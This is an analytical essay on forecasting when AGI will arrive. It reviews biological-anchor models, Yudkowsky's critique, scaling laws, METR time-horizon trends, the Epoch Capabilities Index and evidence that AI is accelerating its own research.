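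He is right that this isn't AGI, and Alpöge's own account supports his point about guidance. His other points are weaker. He wrote two days after the announcement, too early for anyone to have drawn general lessons, and the much shorter version appeared three days later. It is also harder to argue that the Unique Games proof needed a guide, since OpenAI credits the manuscript to its model.

Another possible reply is that AI solves whichever famous problems happen to suit it. This suspicion is reasonable, given hundreds of results and an unknown number of failures. The Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence against it, because people had named it in advance as the hard case. A week before the announcement, forecasts on Metaculus still pointed to 2035.

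Of the earlier claims, Byrnes's comparison with Google seems to have held up worst. It is strictly untested, because he was talking about the search for a new AI paradigm, but no search engine suggests the decisive step in a proof. His point that an idea can stay hidden for a long time still stands, since the Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. But we should now expect such an idea to be found sooner once AI is looking for it, at least when a computer can recognise the answer. The proof does not so far support his argument that a long-missing idea may turn out to be simple, though Alpöge expects the proof to be drastically simplified. The suggestion that LLMs fail whenever a case differs from the textbook is no longer tenable for mathematics.

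Tsvi's prediction has done better. The three years he was asked about ran out in 2026, and there is no clear example of a whole field taking up a concept from an LLM. AI has long produced candidate concepts faster than human scientists, but their quality remains in doubt. The most likely exceptions are only weeks old. For instance, Alpöge's timeline starts with a determinant based on Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on 6 October, and he had the full proof by 16 November. In this case, one mathematician, working with another company's AI, took a technique from an AI's proof and developed it further.

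Go players have adopted ideas from AI on a larger scale. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after the move by DeepMind's AlphaGo that astonished professional players in 2016. Professionals later copied other AI openings that they had once considered bad. They could see that the new moves won games, whereas mathematicians have to find a concept useful in their own work before they adopt it. Mathematicians are at least curious, and on 1 December hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for the talk described in Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

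There may be a way to test for concepts without waiting years for people to adopt them. Tsvi gives full credit for reinventing an idea independently, so in 2023 he proposed training an LLM on text with every trace of angular momentum removed, then giving it some examples and time to think. He would be surprised and impressed if it could then correctly answer questions about angular momentum. When a reader later predicted that a reasoning model would manage this, Tsvi looked into the history and decided he had specified the experiment badly. Physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail before anyone wrote down the cross product, the operation textbooks now use to define it. Leaving the cross product in the training data might reveal most of the idea, but if it is removed, it isn't clear what else should be.

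## How did forecasts based on brains and evolution turn out?

Tsvi and Byrnes predicted what AI would be able to do, while other forecasters have used biology to predict when AGI will arrive. They estimate how much computation a brain performs, or how much evolution needed to produce one, and then work out when AI developers will be able to afford that much. This method works only if computation achieves roughly comparable things in a brain and in a neural network. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

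### Moravec and the retina

The roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye, because it was the best-understood circuit in the nervous system. It detects edges and movement, as robot-vision programs do, which let him estimate that a program would need about a billion operations a second to match it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls scaling this up by the number of nerve cells to get 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. *The Universal Robot*, one of his essays from the 1990s, equates that to the power of 10,000 of the leading supercomputers of the 1980s.

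Accounts differ on when Moravec expected human-level AI. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict it for about 2010. But readers who checked his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, found that he expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough power for it by 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. He also wrote there of "human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. He has since recalled predicting a $10,000 machine by about 2020 or 2030. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040. So it is wrong to say his forecast failed in 2010.

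Moravec's hardware predictions were fairly accurate. In 2004, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed 10 trillion operations a second and cost about $6 million. By 2020, a $500 games console could do about as many. But human-level AI didn't arrive with the hardware. One reason is that Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a mind, while deep learning uses enormous amounts to train one. At 10 trillion operations a second, a brain would perform about 10^22 operations in its first 32 years. Training GPT-3 took at least ten times as many.

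### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a much more thorough model. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is not quite the same as AGI. As Epoch AI explains, she treated compute as the main bottleneck. Her method has three steps:

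1. Estimate how many operations it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Project the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.
3. Find the year in which developers can afford enough of it.

Nobody could measure the requirement directly, so Cotra used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors. Three of them imagine training a network somewhat bigger than a brain. She put the brain at about 10^15 operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and allowed ten times more for an artificial system. From the proportions of existing networks, she inferred that it would have about 3 × 10^14 weights. The cost of training is then

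training operations = F × H × N

where F is the number of operations per second of the model's experience, H is how many seconds of experience it needs before it gets useful feedback, and N is how many such stretches it has to go through. N grows with the number of weights. Cotra was least sure about H, which she called the horizon. If 32 seconds are enough, each stretch costs about 3 × 10^17 operations, and her total of 10^31 corresponds to some 30 trillion stretches. If the AI has to learn from projects that last a year, the total is far higher.

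| Anchor | What the estimate rests on | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
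| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first nerve cells | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution used | No estimate | 10% |

Each anchor implies a different view of how training compares with biology. The lifetime anchor is right only if people can design something that learns almost as efficiently as a child. Cotra thought this unlikely, partly because companies could already have afforded such a training run and would have had strong reasons to try it. The evolution anchor applies if human design saves no computation compared with natural selection. The long-horizon anchor falls between these two. Cotra gave about an 80% chance that this amount of computation or less would be enough, though she could see how someone might say a third. Her main worry was that gradient descent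 might never find the right network even if one existed. Tsvi has similar doubts, so someone who shares them would put much more weight on the last two rows of the table.

For the later steps, she assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the biggest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until it hit 1% of US GDP. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* calculates what these assumptions imply for the evolution anchor over 30 years. Algorithms and cheaper hardware each contribute a factor of about 3,000, and spending contributes a factor of a million, so effective compute grows about 10^13 times.

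Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, an early review on Astral Codex Ten. Cotra assumed that transformative AI wouldn't arrive this century if it needed more computation than evolution had used.

### How much computation did evolution use?

Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems have performed 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. She multiplied the time since the first nerve cells appeared, about 600 million years or 10^16 seconds, by the number of operations all nervous systems perform in a typical second. Tiny worms called nematodes account for much of that number. If about 10^21 of them are alive at once and each performs 10,000 operations a second, they perform 10^25 a second in total. Today's seven or eight billion people perform slightly less.

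Later accounts give numbers that differ from Cotra's. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the anchor at 10^45, 10,000 times her figure. Yudkowsky's essay gives 10^43, which he attributes to somebody on the internet in about 2006, though he says he has forgotten the exact number.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to forecast AGI from any biological number. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently. A nerve cell fires at most a few hundred times a second, and the brain makes up for this by running billions of cells at once, whereas a chip can do billions of steps a second, one after another.

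Yudkowsky says the date of AGI depends on how much hardware people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much hardware they need given that knowledge. Only the hardware supply is easy to graph. Cotra did allow for growing knowledge, through her assumption about algorithms. Yudkowsky replied that researchers switch to different methods rather than just using less compute for the same ones. He estimated that her assumption implied algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since 2006. If so, someone with the methods of 2006 and 50 times as much compute should have been able to match any AI system of 2021. That is absurd, because in 2006 researchers could barely train a network with more than a few layers.

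This is a good argument against treating algorithmic progress as one number, and a chess comparison in the comments on his essay supports it. Modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used. Modern hardware would have cut the cost much more, by well over 1,000 times. But software matters far more for playing at the level of 2015, because the old programs couldn't reach that level with any practical amount of compute.

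Yudkowsky also expected a new method to arrive before the projected date, because three decades is a long time in such a busy field and developers want whatever works soonest. He suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain with the training techniques of 2021, would level off at about the ability of GPT-4, which didn't exist yet. Models have since far surpassed GPT-4, but partly because of new kinds of training, so nobody has tested his exact claim.

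Yudkowsky has an imaginary Open Philanthropy point out that these two complaints are in tension. If better methods will let AGI take less computation than Cotra thought, her estimate is at least a rough upper limit. If her imagined network would never work, her estimate is not a limit, but then he can't be sure that her date is too late. Yudkowsky admits "there's some justice to that". He still maintains that her estimate tells us very little and, separately, that he expects AGI sooner.

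Yudkowsky also notes that forecasts of human-level AI tend to put it about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. Cotra's side replies that her method would have given a date of about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky's own early record is no better, since at 19 he predicted that AI would surpass people by 2020.

### Is evolution an upper bound?

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agrees with most of the criticisms of the model he has heard but still values it for setting limits. The evolution anchor is the natural upper limit. Evolution produced general intelligence blindly, with 10^41 operations, so engineers who know what they are looking for should need no more.

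Cotra adds that evolution was wasteful. Animal populations were as large as their surroundings could feed, probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and survival often depended on luck. AI had also done better than a comparison with evolution would suggest. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft at a high level, yet its whole training took less computation than evolution used in a second. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish.

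The main objection to Cotra's estimate of 10^41 operations is that it counts only nerve cells, although digestion, disease and weather also affected which genomes survived. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* therefore counts one operation a second for every relevant atom and arrives at 10^70, but its own inputs (10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a million times more for everything else, and 10^16 seconds) multiply to 10^60. Either total is far out of reach. The essay acknowledges that developers probably won't need nearly that much, because they have working brains to learn from. Simulating an animal's digestion also seems unnecessary for building AI. But a developer who wanted to repeat evolution's search would need to simulate some kind of environment, and Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation for that. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological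 Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews such criticisms and tries an estimate based on thermodynamics instead.

Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. People can only look back on a history in which it evolved, so we can't infer from this one success how often that happens. If intelligence fails to evolve on most planets like ours, a search that used 10^41 operations would usually find nothing.

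The evolution anchor is still decent evidence that the necessary computation is not absurdly large, but it is much less useful as a limit on dates. In Cotra's model, that anchor by itself doesn't reach a 50% chance until about 2090, and having enough computation for a search doesn't mean anyone knows how to set one up.

### What was wrong with the growth rate

By 2022, Cotra had moved her own median forecast to 2040. In his 2026 review, Alexander concludes that her model was right about most things but badly underestimated the growth of effective compute. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. Alexander's figures come from a 2025 report by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data.

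About three-quarters of the error, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 3 times. Computation also grew somewhat faster than she expected, at 3.6 times a year instead of about 2.8. (Her figure for total growth was also 3.6, by coincidence.)

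Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019. By the end of that period, researchers needed 44 times less computation to match the accuracy of the 2012 network, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, because nobody can optimise directly for a system that doesn't exist yet. Her reason was sensible, but she adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Later research found, as the chess comparison had suggested, that measured progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 network had become easy.

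### Working out the years

Growth multiplies, so it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If effective compute grows *g* times a year, it takes

years = gap ÷ log₁₀(*g*)

to close a gap of a given number of orders of magnitude. Alexander puts the gap between GPT-3 and AGI at about twelve. At 3.6 times a year, each year covers 0.556 of an order of magnitude, so twelve take 21.6 years. At 10.7 times, each year covers 1.029, and twelve take 11.7 years. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one.

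The table does the same sum for several of Cotra's anchors, starting from the roughly 10^23 operations that GPT-3 took.

| Target | Gap in orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor | 5 | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Short-horizon anchor | 8 | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Alexander's round figure | 12 | 21.6 | 11.7 |
| Long-horizon anchor | 15 | 27.0 | 14.6 |
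| Evolution anchor | 18 | 32.4 | 17.5 |

If Cotra had used the image-recognition study's estimate without adjusting it and changed nothing else, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years, or about 13 with the correct figure for algorithmic progress.

The full model is more complicated than this sum. Cotra's median was 2052 rather than 2042 partly because growth in her model slows once spending reaches its ceiling, in about 2040. Crox got the corrected date that Alexander quotes, 2030, by putting the new growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, not Cotra's original. Davidson had added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which had already moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

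The calculation also shows why the anchors, which people argued about for a decade, mattered less than one growth rate they neglected. With growth of 10.7 times a year, an anchor that is too low by a factor of 1,000 delays the date by only about three years. Alexander reports that dropping every anchor except a brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But this is reassuring only while that growth continues, and only if present methods can reach AGI with an affordable amount of compute, which Tsvi and Byrnes believe they can't.

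### Who was right?

Cotra's view that progress would be steady and measurable has held up well. AI improved after 2020 mainly because developers used more compute and used it more efficiently, and the trend did not depend on a new paradigm. Alexander counts only one notable break since her report, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and he doesn't consider it the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind.

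Yudkowsky's expectation that AGI would come well before 2050 looks better than Cotra's median, although the new method he expected hasn't appeared. Alexander credits his general argument that either deep learning would succeed early or people would find something else. Yudkowsky can also fairly point out that Cotra's forecast went wrong on the growth of knowledge, which he had said nobody knew how to graph. Cotra's single value for that growth made the model too confident, as Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research argued about two years after the report. The model gave only about a 10% chance to the dates that many people now consider most likely.

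None of this establishes how much computation AGI needs. The review corrected upward the growth rate of effective compute, which people can measure, but didn't change the anchors. Alexander says the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it feels as if it still has to go, but critics dispute that feeling about the remaining distance. At the corrected rate, effective compute has so far passed only the lowest anchor, the lifetime median of 10^28. It did so in about 2025 without producing AGI, as one would expect if people don't yet know how to build something that learns as efficiently as a child. At the same rate, it will pass the short-horizon median in about 2028.

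For similar reasons, the corrected date of 2030 is not a successful forecast. AGI hasn't arrived, so the date matches only what many people think, and they formed their opinions partly from the same data on compute and partly from Cotra's model. Crox also chose the new inputs after seeing what had happened. A model with so many adjustable inputs can produce a wide range of dates, and Yudkowsky had already joked in 2021 that it must have been adjusted to give thirty years. The rate of algorithmic progress was also measured on tasks that AI can already do, and it may be different for abilities it still lacks.

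## When is it sound to extend a machine-learning trend?

A forecaster who reasons from growing compute to AGI relies on four links:

1. More compute and data lower a model's prediction error.
2. Lower prediction error raises its scores on benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks.
3. A model with higher scores can do more real work.
4. Enough progress on the kinds of work that people measure amounts to AGI.

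Researchers have measured the first link in great detail but have hardly measured the last, so even a very regular trend may be poor evidence about AGI.

### From inputs to prediction error

The best-known formula for the first link comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained over 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text and fitted the curve

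loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss is the average prediction error per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the error that scaling cannot remove. A and B set how much error comes from having too few weights or too little text, and the exponents a and b set how quickly that error shrinks. The team's values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

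DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable error, the 0.251, came from too little text. DeepMind then used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives it 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.937, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests.

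In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from the paper's charts and found that the published values didn't fit it well. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have required over 600,000 training runs. The new fit raised E, the estimated error floor, to about 1.82, which reduced Chinchilla's distance above the floor from 0.247 to about 0.157. Refitting alone had cut the estimated room for improvement by more than a third.

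The paper's practical advice to train on about 20 tokens of text per weight still held after the correction. Companies have since used far more text per weight, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 used over 200 tokens per weight. The formula also covers only the text-prediction stage, not the training on checkable tasks that has produced much of the progress since 2024.

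### Why a lower loss doesn't identify new abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it doesn't show which ones became easier to predict. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on carrying a digit correctly in a sum. If the model's probability for the right digit rises from 1% to 99%, its average loss falls by less than 0.0005. Slightly better guesses at common words could produce the same fall, so a forecaster who knew the future loss exactly couldn't tell from it whether the model had learned to add.

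In OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, loss fell smoothly across the whole family of models, but accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply. The model with 13 billion weights got fewer than 10% of the additions right, while the one with 175 billion got about 80%.

Some of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many disappear if a model gets partial credit for a nearly correct answer. This helps explain the jumps but is of limited use for prediction, since a forecaster would have to know in advance which partial measure to track and how high it must go. Many forecasters therefore ignore the loss and extend the trend in test scores directly.

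### METR's time horizon

The most widely used of these trends comes from METR and tracks the time horizon of AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called this the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

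*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate a model's time horizon. They time human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimate how the model's chance of success changes with the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and its odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. It will complete 80% of two-hour tasks, 67% of four-hour tasks and 33% of sixteen-hour tasks. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't be relied on to complete a day's work. The eight hours refer to the time a human expert would take, and the model may finish much sooner.

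METR's first data, published in March 2025, showed the leading horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) added longer tasks and got the same figure, 196 days, for the whole period, but growth had sped up towards the end. According to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the long-run trend in January implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She guessed 24 hours to allow for the faster recent pace, and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

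*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites coverage in The Information, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, more than twice what the long-run trend had predicted. The comparison isn't exact, because METR changed the set of tasks in between.

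### How much can the horizon tell a forecaster?

METR's time horizons are very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler calculates that if the human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

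The doubling time is much more robust and matters more for a forecast. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the recent rate and 40 months at the old one. If the starting point is wrong by a factor of 2.3, those estimates change by only about four and eight months. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might change the doubling time itself.

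An hour of human work is also an uneven unit of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In *General capability* (2026), Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has a unit that means the same amount anywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for warming. This undermines claims that AI is speeding up or slowing down more than it undermines predictions of when a model will pass a specified test, because those predictions only need the curve to stay regular.

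### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Leading models usually get close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, after which the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A statistical model gives each AI system an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the numbers that best fit all the known scores. Two systems that never took the same test can still be compared if other systems' scores connect the tests they took. The size of a point is arbitrary, because Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

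Epoch AI fits straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they came out. The line for models without extended reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises about 6 points a year, while the line for reasoning models, which starts in September 2024, rises 14. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a top score of about 146, but Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That difference of about 28 points is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

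Even the steeper line was a little low, giving 168 for that week with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 landed at the very top of that range. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, was also above the line in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. From Claude Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, the record rose by 11.5 points, or about 28 a year. Five months is too short to establish a new slope, but these results make a slowdown in 2026 very unlikely.

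The index measures only the abilities its benchmarks test. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The fourth, in which models tackle unusual machine-learning problems without outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. So the faster trend may describe the tasks that companies trained their models on better than it describes AI in general.

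### From scores to work

From the start, METR considered the length of task a model could complete a useful measure of ability, but thought its connection with practical effects was unclear. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that models were improving very fast but still couldn't reliably do fairly low-skilled office work, such as that of a remote assistant.

In its November 2026 update, METR tested part of the connection by adding work that depends on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong got a similar result when testing models on Epoch's own work.

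Judgement may still be improving despite these results, because most of them are single measurements and a forecaster needs several over time to see a trend. Epoch's average score on its own work rose during 2026, so judgement may be on a second curve that lags the first, but nobody has enough measurements yet to say by how much.

### Three conditions for extending a trend

Extending a trend is sound if three conditions hold. Whatever caused the trend must continue, or something equally strong must replace it. The measure must keep tracking the thing you want to predict. And that thing must be the same kind of task as the ones measured, so that you are predicting only more of what has already happened.

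It is easy to satisfy one of these conditions and forget the others. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output, which had been doubling about every ten years, into a general law of progress. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected technological change to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. World coal output has grown about twelvefold since 1900, whereas doubling every decade would have multiplied it by nearly 6,000. Adams was wrong about the cause, since engines came to run on oil, gas and electricity. He was also wrong to use tonnes of coal as a measure of the progress of thought.

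Forecasters can also be too quick to predict that a trend will break. Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, Brian, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed the sources of progress in machine-learning hardware and found several running out. For instance, engineers had already made most of the easy gains from writing better low-level instructions for chips. He concluded that AI progress was slowing or would soon slow, and put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 5%. AI has improved faster since then. He had good reasons to think particular methods were nearly exhausted, but he underestimated the methods that would replace them, above all reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

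### AI as a cause of its own progress

One cause of the recent trend is AI's own research work, which hardly existed before 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that this work is probably the main reason. The interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also isn't fully independent of the ECI results, because the main published measure was an internal version of that index.

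Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Progress comes partly from growth in training compute, which hasn't sped up in the same way, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows only with the square root of labour, so researchers would need the equivalent of four to nine times as much labour.

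The easier discoveries then run out sooner and each new one takes more work, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold the faster pace. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff informally report. Progress will keep accelerating if each new model is much more useful to researchers than the last. Otherwise it will drop back towards the old rate.

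### Money, power, chips and data to 2030

The older causes are easier to measure. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by the end of the decade.

| Input | Largest run in 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power, spread over several US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
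| Data, including images, audio and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |

Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be possible by 2030, with power the tightest limit. At the recent growth rate of 3.6 times a year, training compute would reach about 8,000 times GPT-4's between 2023 and 2030, so physical limits need not break the trend before then.

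At 20 tokens per weight, a run of that size would have about 40 trillion weights and use 800 trillion tokens, over 50 times as many as Llama 3. A separate Epoch estimate puts the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens, even allowing for several passes over it. Companies would have to make up the difference with video, private data or model-generated material. With the corrected Chinchilla values, such a run would end up less than 0.02 above the error floor. This extends the formula far beyond the models used to fit it, but it suggests that text prediction would then have little avoidable error left, and later gains may have to come from other kinds of training.

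Money looks like the firmest limit on compute growth after 2030. Suppose the largest training run costs $500 million today and the price of computation halves every two and a half years. For compute to keep growing 3.6 times a year, spending on the largest run would have to grow about 2.7 times a year. It would reach roughly $28 billion in four years, which the biggest companies could perhaps afford, and $1.5 trillion in eight, about 5% of the present US economy. Some growth has come from longer training runs instead of more spending, but companies can't lengthen runs indefinitely.

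If compute stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop. Algorithms improving at their recent rate would add a little under half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year, compared with a total of just over one now. The real figure would probably be lower, because researchers need more compute to test new algorithms. A forecast of AGI in 2040, unlike a forecast of AGI before about 2030, therefore can't assume that inputs will keep growing at roughly the present rate.

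### Is AI progress like Moore's law?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, from 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. That is about 26 doublings in 53 years. No single technique lasted that long. Engineers changed the materials in the transistor, then its shape, and later began printing circuits with extreme ultraviolet light.

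Supporters of the scaling view hope that AI will follow the same pattern. Astral Codex Ten estimates the wait for a new paradigm with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long as it already has. Under this rule, the chance of a successor within t years is t/(t + age), where age is the number of years the current paradigm has lasted. LLMs date from about 2017, so a comparable invention has a 25% chance of arriving within three years and 31% within four. This is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing else, but it rests on a single interval. It also estimates the wait for only one new paradigm, and AGI might need two or three.

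Moore's law was also easier to extrapolate than trends in AI. Chipmakers usually had the next technique working in a laboratory years before they needed it, and they planned their investments around a shared timetable. More importantly, the trend measured the number of transistors, which was what chipmakers wanted to increase, whereas AI forecasters want to predict general intelligence from scores on particular tests.

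Even in the chip industry, clock speed stopped following its long-term trend. Intel's processors went from 5 million cycles a second in 1978 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every two and three-quarter years. Faster chips then became too hot, so engineers put several processors on each chip instead. If the trend had continued, chips would now run at about a trillion cycles a second, but the fastest ordinary ones manage around 6 billion. A forecaster in 2004 would have done well by extending the trend in transistor counts, but extending the equally smooth curve for clock speed would have given an answer more than 100 times too high.

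### Which links the critics attack

Tsvi and Byrnes can accept that more compute lowers the loss, that training raises scores on tasks like those it rewards, and that models will do a good deal of useful work. If METR's recent doubling time holds, models will complete half of its year-long software tasks by about mid-2028. The non-convergence view is compatible with that forecast, so a critic who disputed it would need a separate reason, such as a shortage of electricity.

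They object to the last link, and to the link between scores and work wherever the work is hard to check. Tsvi claims that LLMs lack the means to form good new concepts, which amounts to denying the third condition. If he is right, AGI requires a kind of thinking that the measured tasks leave out, and a longer horizon on those tasks doesn't bring AGI closer. METR's results on judgement are consistent with this claim, but also with judgement improving more slowly.

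AI research is the awkward case, because much of it is easy to check. A researcher can quickly see whether a new algorithm trains a model with less compute. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports the AI Futures team's guess that AI would need a time horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously improve itself. If the horizon is one working week in September 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach three weeks in early 2027 and three months that autumn. The guess comes with a warning that the equivalent figure on METR's chart could be completely different.

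If a model got that far, it could speed up the search for whatever deep learning lacks, even though it lacked the same thing. This is compatible with Byrnes's view, since he thinks the missing algorithm is fairly simple and tests would reveal a program that learned much better. Tsvi thinks researchers must first work out which questions to ask, and models helping with that would need the kind of judgement that METR found weakest.

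## How should a forecaster weigh the two views?

A forecaster who can't tell whether deep learning lacks something essential doesn't have to guess. You can give each possibility a probability, make a separate forecast for each, and combine them:

P(AGI by T) = w × F1(T) + (1 − w) × F2(T)

Here T is a date, such as the end of 2035, and w is the chance that current methods, with incremental improvements, are enough for AGI. F1(T) is the chance that AGI arrives by T if they are enough, and F2(T) is the chance that it does if it needs a new paradigm. F1 should be below 1 for most dates, because good enough methods still take time to scale up, and money may limit the growth of compute after 2030.

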